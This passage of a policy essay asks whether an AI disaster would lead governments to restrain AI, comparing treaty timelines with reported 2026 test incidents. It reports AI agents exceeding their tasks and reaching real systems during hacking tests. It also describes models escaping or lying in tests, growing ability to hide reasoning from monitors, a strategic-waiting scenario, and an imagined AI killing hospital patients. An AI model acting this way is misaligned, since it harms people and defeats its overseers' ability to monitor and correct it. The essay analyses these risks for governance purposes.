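Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees with about half of the essay but thinks it misunderstands fire alarms, which people often ignore. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting with actors stays in the room even when an alarm rings. Grace argues that people usually escape danger in a messier way. Evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking first, which makes it easier for the rest. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace admits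 that, for AI, the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

Evidence from the past year supports Grace on the main point. By the end of November 2026, heads of government were talking publicly about keeping AI under human control, and no single event had made it respectable to do so. But Yudkowsky also predicted that disagreement would last until very near the end, and it has lasted so far, as Trump's "hoax" remark showed.

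Recognising that AI caused a disaster is also easier than understanding why. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo 1 spacecraft, which caught fire on the launch pad in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to its probable source, worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and change the design. AI developers grow their models through training and cannot trace a failure to its source in this way. Instead, they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

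That comparison is a little too bleak. OpenAI did identify patterns in its agents' training that had probably encouraged them to break rules, although that finding is much less definite than a worn wire. A duty to warn would not require knowing the cause, just as it did not after Chernobyl, but a rule about which systems are too dangerous to build would.

### What companies and testers found in 2026

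Some of the signs that would matter most appear first inside a few companies, which may not notice them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's four cases of models reaching outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed the fourth, from January, which the company came across in August while assembling records to show METR, the nonprofit that also examined the July incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

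A warning can arrive late even when nobody hides anything. One of Anthropic's models broke into a real system about seven months before anyone at the company knew, although the company looked hard for problems and published what it found.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem. In a few of its hacking tests, agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI reported this in August and paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, started to monitor tests as they ran, and cleared most of its work to resume, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An organisation that controls its own systems can go from warning to remedy in weeks.

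METR's reviews in the autumn were more reassuring about the present than about the future. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

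If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, it will grow as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Because of the same limits, people would probably survive a failure now. This supports the first half of the optimistic argument, that weak systems fail first, but casts doubt on the second, that people would then fix the problem in time.

Much of the relevant evidence is also confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, includes METR's main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing the evidence might shorten the lead time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in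 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If people learn only in November that models may have crossed a threshold by July, they have less time to act.

Outsiders see more than they used to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the danger that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside the companies' control. Employees also talk to reporters. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer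 believed the strongest models could be released safely. But governments can't easily check what they learn in these ways.

Monitoring is getting harder at the same time. Developers often use one AI model to watch another, and the monitor works best when it can read the reasoning the other model writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

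One test used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without writing out any working. A recent OpenAI model solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to.

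These results make the strategic-waiting argument more plausible, because a system that planned to wait could hide more of its planning from monitors. They are not evidence that any system does this, since the tests measured what models can do on request, and the institute gave no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

Change also might not be gradual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The optimistic argument depends on a period when AI systems can do damage but cannot yet win, and a sudden jump would remove that period.

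### What governments could finish in 6, 12 or 36 months

Even a clear warning is useful only if governments have time to respond. The table gives the time from each shock to the adoption of an agreement and to its entry into force. For the Montreal Protocol, the time is counted from the 1985 report of the ozone hole. The liability convention is the one that followed the wreck of the Torrey Canyon.

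| Agreement | Adopted after | In force after | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | 17 days | 17 days | Aimed at private groups |
| Nuclear notification convention | 5 months | 6 months | Warnings only |
| Hotline | 8 months | 8 months | A communications link |
| Partial test ban | 9 months | 11 months | Underground tests allowed |
| Health Regulations | 26 months | 51 months | No inspections or penalties |
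| Basel III | 27 months | Over 50 months, through national law | Lenders outside banking left out |
| Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 44 months | Use of CFCs halved, not ended |
| Oil pollution liability convention | 32 months | 99 months | Payment for spills, not prevention |
| Pandemic Agreement | 64 months | Not yet | Weak duties to share vaccines |

With a lead time of 6 months, Resolution 1373 would have been in force, but the notification convention would have come into force a day too late. With 12 months, the hotline and the test ban would also have been in place, though the test ban only just. All four measures were narrow. The AI equivalents might be a duty to report incidents, a channel for urgent messages between governments, or a ban on a practice that the main powers could easily give up. These could be worth having, but none would stop a company from training a dangerous system.

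On these precedents, extending the lead time from one year to three would have given governments four more adopted agreements, including the costly ones on banks and CFCs, but no additional rules in force.

The times in the table may overstate how long an AI agreement would take. Most of the governments involved did not believe they faced a deadline, and Resolution 1373 shows how fast governments can move when a few of them have the power to decide. Countries can also start to apply a treaty before it binds them. The companies that build the most capable AI are in only a few countries, so a deal among those countries would not need dozens of ratifications.

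An agreement that limited AI development would also need a way to check compliance, which most of the agreements in the table lacked. Two arms treaties that did not follow a disaster show roughly how long it can take to start inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles in December 1987, and inspectors began work the following July, almost seven months later. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and its first inspections took place in June 1997, 53 months later.

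If negotiators matched the speed of the Chernobyl conventions, 5 months, and then set up inspections as quickly as under the missile treaty, 7 months, the process would take 12 months. A lead time of 6 months would be too short, and one of 12 would leave no margin. If investigators first needed 7 months to establish who was responsible, as the United States did after WannaCry, the total would rise to 19 months. A negotiation as slow as the one after SARS, followed by inspections set up as quickly as those for missiles, would take 33 months, just within a lead time of 36. The same negotiation followed by inspections set up as slowly as those for chemical weapons would take 79 months.

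Even the 12-month figure is optimistic. The missile treaty took six years of intermittent talks, and its inspectors could recognise missiles by sight. Inspectors of AI would have to work out what thousands of chips in a data centre were computing without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets. No international body does this today.

Governments may be able to lengthen the lead time. It ends when AI systems reach a dangerous level of ability, so halting work on the most capable systems would keep the remaining time from shrinking, at least until a developer that had kept working caught up. The nuclear powers similarly paused testing from 1958 to 1961, and their pause lasted without inspectors partly because each side could detect most of the tests it cared about. A pause in AI training would be harder to observe from outside, so it might add months rather than years.

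### Forecasts of when the time runs out

The lead time is the gap between two dates, both unknown. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*). In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation (Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He also saw about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and become better than any human expert before 2029.

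Christiano and Erdil were forecasting different things, a takeover and full automation, so their dates do not directly contradict each other. A takeover could happen before machines can do every job, and people might reach full automation without losing control. "High risk" also doesn't specify a probability, and someone who thought a takeover by 2029 had a 20% chance might well call that high. The two do seem to disagree about the likely pace of AI progress, but their headline dates alone don't show by how much.

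Neither forecast the lead time. If Christiano's fear came true at the end of 2029 and the first unmistakable disaster happened in mid-2028, governments would have 18 months, enough for agreements like those of 1963 and 1986. If people could instead regain control until 2040, a disaster in 2039 would leave one year, while a disaster in 2030 would leave ten, more than the oil liability convention needed to enter into force.

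## Whether an AI disaster would lead states to restrain AI, and how to prepare

Even if an AI disaster came with years to spare, governments might not respond by slowing AI down. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American leaders spent more on science rather than proposing limits on rockets. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled from its level before the launch, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the EA Forum. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but the satellite made them act on it. An AI disaster could similarly persuade governments that AI is powerful and that they need more of it.

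### Eight tests for a disaster

A disaster would have to score well on eight tests to create strong pressure for limits on AI development. The table applies these tests to three commonly discussed events. The grades are rough judgements.

| Test | AI-assisted pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Leap in military capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it likely? | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Would it come early enough to act on? | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain |
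| Would it be visceral? | Yes | If services stop | Uncertain |
| Would it be sudden? | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Would it be unexpected? | Yes | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Would people attribute it to AI? | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Would it turn people against further development? | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Is a response available? | Narrow ones | Narrow ones | Hardly any |

Surprise matters because people seldom change their minds when events match what they already expected. Attribution here means that people believe AI caused the disaster, so a disaster could meet this condition even if AI had little to do with it, much as many Americans blamed Iraq for September 11.

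The seventh test is the hardest to pass, but it matters only for agreements that restrain the technology. After Chernobyl, governments that fully intended to build more reactors still accepted a duty to warn their neighbours. Similarly, a disaster that left people as keen on AI as before could lead to a duty to report incidents, but probably not to a limit on what companies may build.

### A pandemic, a blackout and a better drone

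If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen that killed millions, many people might never learn of AI's part in it. The pathogen's genes might not show that a chatbot helped design it. Scientists might not even agree that it was designed, as the dispute over COVID-19's origin suggests. The best evidence would be the terrorist's conversations with the model, but the company might have deleted them or might prefer not to look. A careful attacker could also split the questions across several accounts, or run a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

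Proof of AI's role might not turn people against it either, because researchers would be using AI to develop the vaccine. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies replying that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies could add that a smarter model would not have been fooled.

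Hackers cut off the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours in December 2015. In May 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which shut its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated but left little impression on the public abroad, so public attention seems to depend on disruption to daily life, especially in a rich country.

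Investigators could often detect AI's part in such an attack from its speed or from the AI company's records. But officials have warned of these attacks for so long that another might not surprise anyone, and the gang or government behind it would be a more obvious target for public anger than AI. People would also want better defences. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. The company argued for continuing to develop such models because the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence.

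A military leap is the least likely of the three to lead states to restrain AI. Suppose AI wrote software that let one drone defeat ten of today's best. Generals would recognize AI's part in the leap, but they might keep it secret, and the public might see it as ordinary progress. The war in Ukraine has already made armed drones and ground robots familiar. Soldiers' families may also prefer that machines take the risks. A government that saw a rival with such software would want its own.

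The earlier illustration shows how this can work against an agreement. There, an agreement would avert a loss of 50 billion dollars and joining it would cost 2 billion, so a state would sign if it put the probability of the harm above 4%. Suppose that a military demonstration raises the state's estimate from 1% to 5%, but also persuades it that AI is more valuable than it thought, so that joining now costs 5 billion dollars. The threshold for signing rises to 10%, and the state refuses even though it now thinks the harm is five times as likely.

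### Building more AI for defence

A reasonable response to many disasters is to speed up the technologies that protect people instead of slowing down the ones that threaten them, an approach sometimes called defensive acceleration. A hospital under attack from AI agents needs software that finds and repairs its weaknesses before the agents exploit them, and a treaty would not provide that. Better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks would help in the next pandemic, whatever its cause.

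But defence may come too late or cost too much. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that people might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period when AI can attack them before that work is finished. With biological weapons, attack may stay cheaper than defence indefinitely.

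Defensive acceleration also does little to prevent loss of control. A model good enough to defend a power grid can probably attack one, and if its developers cannot be sure of its aims, making it more capable adds to the danger. A criminal cyberattack, the most likely of the three disasters, would therefore encourage defensive acceleration, which suits that threat but could make a worse disaster more likely.

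A disaster in which an AI system acted on its own would make "build more" a less natural response, but people might not recognise that an AI had caused it. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines such a case in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. An AI system in charge of intensive care equipment decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand. News of the deaths emerges one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

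Elmore concludes that people will recognise an example of the danger only if they already understand it. The July incident was easier to interpret than the imaginary one, because two companies published what they knew, but experts still argued over whether to blame the agents or the test.

### Whether repeated incidents dull the alarm

Yudkowsky and Soares recall people arguing, around 2010, that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and most people paid little attention. They call this pattern the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious. The first alarm comes too early and is easy to dismiss, so later, better-founded alarms seem like old news. On this view, each escape attempt will be slightly more competent and slightly less newsworthy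 than the last, until one succeeds.

A reader's comment beneath Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who makes a related point: "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." A failed attempt nearly always looks amateurish, because it failed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users in early 2023, Microsoft adjusted it, and people treated the threats as a joke instead of evidence. Gwern compares this with the "normalisation of deviance" that precedes many industrial accidents. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damaged seals after several earlier flights, and managers came to accept the damage because those shuttles had landed safely.

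Presentation can affect how much of a gradual change people notice. In experiments on climate change, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed some participants a graph of rising winter temperatures and others a record of whether a lake had frozen each year. Those who saw the lake record thought the change was more serious. An AI safety institute might similarly get more attention by announcing that models had crossed a stated threshold than by publishing another slightly worse score.

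But there is a good case that small incidents help, because institutions can learn from events the public forgets. Three Mile Island led to the nuclear operators' institute, and the failure of the Herstatt bank led to the committee that wrote Basel III 36 years later. Aviation is the best example. Investigators study every crash in detail, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit this with keeping fatal accidents in the United States below one per twenty million flight hours.

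These two views are compatible, since the public can grow bored with incidents while specialists write better rules about them. The evidence from 2026 is mildly encouraging. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026) reported in September that escapes from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with a researcher's resignation, had intensified the debate over regulation. So far the effects of the incidents seem to have accumulated. But five months is too short to rule out habituation, and the institutions that grew out of small incidents took years or decades to become useful, which may be too slow for AI.

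### Soares's test case

Soares (2022), who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that COVID-19 had already tested whether a disaster would prompt governments to act. In early 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. By October 2022 he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed millions, he reasoned, they would not manage to restrain AI, which is much harder. Only a few researchers wanted the virus experiments, often with public money, while enormous commercial forces favour rapid progress in AI.

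Soares considered two replies. One was that AI might need only modest help from governments, a reply he found hard to understand. The other was that sympathetic advisers were still young and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

Readers raised stronger objections beneath the post:

- Governments had responded forcefully to other threats, including September 11, the Y2K computer bug and the danger of loose nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse.
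- COVID-19 is a single case, and a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one.
- Campaigners outside the movement expect to spend six to ten years on a significant law, so eighteen months was too early to give up.
- AI companies might change course after a scare even if governments did not.

A reader who had worked on British policy during the pandemic reported the opposite experience from Soares's and thought influencing policy was fairly easy. Another reader said Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill because too few voters were asking for it. That suggests the campaign for the money was weak, which is easier to fix than governments being generally unable to act.

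The successes on the readers' list, though, did not require any government to halt an industry that it was counting on for growth and military strength. Fixing the Y2K bug cost a great deal, but everyone who paid for it wanted their own computers to keep working. Through its programme for securing Soviet weapons, the United States gave money to the governments it asked to cooperate.

One reader asked whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change Soares's mind. The American order limiting federal funding came 31 months later. Soares was right that the pandemic would not soon produce an international ban. His conclusion about AI is less certain, because people never agreed that the research had caused the pandemic, and an AI disaster might have a clearer cause.

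### What governments could prepare

Governments can prepare for a disaster without knowing what form it will take. Wilkinson and colleagues want them to draft agreements in advance, and cite the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases as an example. Such a draft would settle the main duties, the technical and political language, and in general terms how to check compliance. It would consist of separate modules, so governments could adopt the part that fitted the crisis, and would include a way to amend it. Drafting also lets governments discuss a text without committing themselves to it, as they did with the nuclear guidelines before Chernobyl.

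Wilkinson and colleagues propose writing agreed "red lines" into these drafts. If an AI system crossed one, for instance by helping to design a biological weapon, certain procedures would start automatically. Red lines are useful only if governments agree on them beforehand and can tell when a system has crossed one. Elmore had expected the arrival of AI systems that could copy themselves without help to be the last good chance of a warning, but little changed when they arrived.

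Under the proposals, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would have formal roles in a crisis, with staff close to political leaders and teams ready to work across borders. Private channels between governments would let officials explain an incident before others misread it. Governments would also investigate incidents jointly, so that several of them could name a cause together. Joint investigations may be the most valuable proposal, given how much trouble disputes over the cause created after WannaCry and COVID-19.

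| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ready-made treaty | Private drafts; no announced negotiations between governments |
| Agreed red lines | A voluntary US–China statement on nuclear weapons; no general set |
| Crisis role for safety institutes | Institutes test models and cooperate; no joint emergency powers |
| Government back-channel | US–China incident channel announced; no published procedures |
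| Contacts between experts | Working; regular international meetings since 2023 |
| Power to shut down a model | An American export law, already used; a dedicated bill in committee |

Experts can already talk to one another across borders, but governments have not agreed on what to do with their advice. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still calling for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could provide part of an agreement, but negotiations on it are due in 2027.

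### What a finished draft contains

The most complete draft agreement so far comes from Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who wrote it out article by article. It would stop work towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would have a seat on its executive council and a veto. Other countries could join, and those that stayed out would lose access to advanced AI chips.

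The main limits apply to training, the process that produces a model, and the draft measures them in arithmetic operations:

- Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10²² operations would need neither.
- Further training of models that already exist would have a lower ceiling, 10²³ operations.

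These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum.

The draft concentrates on specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few factories, because inspectors could not watch every computer. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, an owner breaking the rules would have to run them continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and in practice considerably longer. Reaching 10²² would take about a week, so small violations would be much harder to prevent than large ones.

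To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices built into the chips could later do some of the inspectors' work. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other measures to disrupt its project.

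The draft also bans some research, though it calls such bans "normally a bad idea". It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after three years what took 27 times as many at the start. Without limits on research, the ceiling on computing would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary home computers. Governments would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing and gathering intelligence on the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

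Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, cost companies and investors money, expose secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will does not exist, and that new methods needing less computing could make the agreement fail. A draft like this needs regular revision, or it may be out of date when a disaster comes.

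The MIRI draft also lacks the government backing that the nuclear guidelines and the hotline proposals had before the shock came, and it would require far more than either. It proposes starting with transparency and trust-building measures and adding the burdensome limits later. Those early stages resemble what governments have agreed to after past shocks, so a policy entrepreneur would do well to have them ready as separate documents.

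### Haste, abuse and delay

Rules written in a panic can be bad ones. Resolution 1373, for example, required states to criminalise terrorism without defining it. Drafting rules in advance partly addresses this by moving the argument over definitions to a calmer time, but it doesn't settle how long the rules should last. The bank rules after 2008 were loosened, while Resolution 1373 stayed in place. AI rules could follow both patterns if the limits on companies weaken while the new powers over researchers and users remain. An expiry date would protect people from a bad emergency power, but it would also end a useful limit on training when attention had faded. Emergency powers and limits on companies should therefore probably last for different lengths of time.

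Wilkinson and colleagues recognise that emergency powers could be abused, so they would allow these powers to start only under conditions defined beforehand, and would subject them to courts and strict transparency. But somebody has to decide whether those conditions have been met. In July, OpenAI took eleven days to recognise its own agents, and a government in that position would have had to act on a guess or wait.

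On the larger risk of authoritarian rule, Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing is worse, because the people who controlled the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, could gain unrivalled power. That is a serious argument for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't would be accepting the surveillance for little benefit.

Planning for a disaster can also become a reason to wait for one. Miotti (2026) wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Türk told the Human Rights Council that delay benefits only the big technology companies and their backers, according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026). In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls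 at the UN for restraint but said the situation needed practical solutions.

Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before a disaster. Most of what they propose would help whether agreement comes before or after one. For example, governments could sign a drafted duty to report incidents without waiting for a disaster. Preparation is a more tempting excuse for delay when governments would consider a measure only in an emergency, such as a halt to training, because a finished draft can look like progress.

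Some people who worry about AI say they hope for a small disaster. Elmore rightly calls this callous, since the victims would be people who had no part in the argument. A reader of the post suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", which an election or an alarming demonstration can create without hurting anyone.

Hoping for disaster is also bad strategy, because it gives people a reason to neglect precautions that would prevent it and to exaggerate ambiguous evidence. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* notes that critics already accuse AI researchers of overstating signs of misalignment. A campaign caught exaggerating would find it harder to persuade people when the evidence was good. More deaths would not necessarily lead to a better agreement either, as the comparison of SARS with COVID-19 showed.
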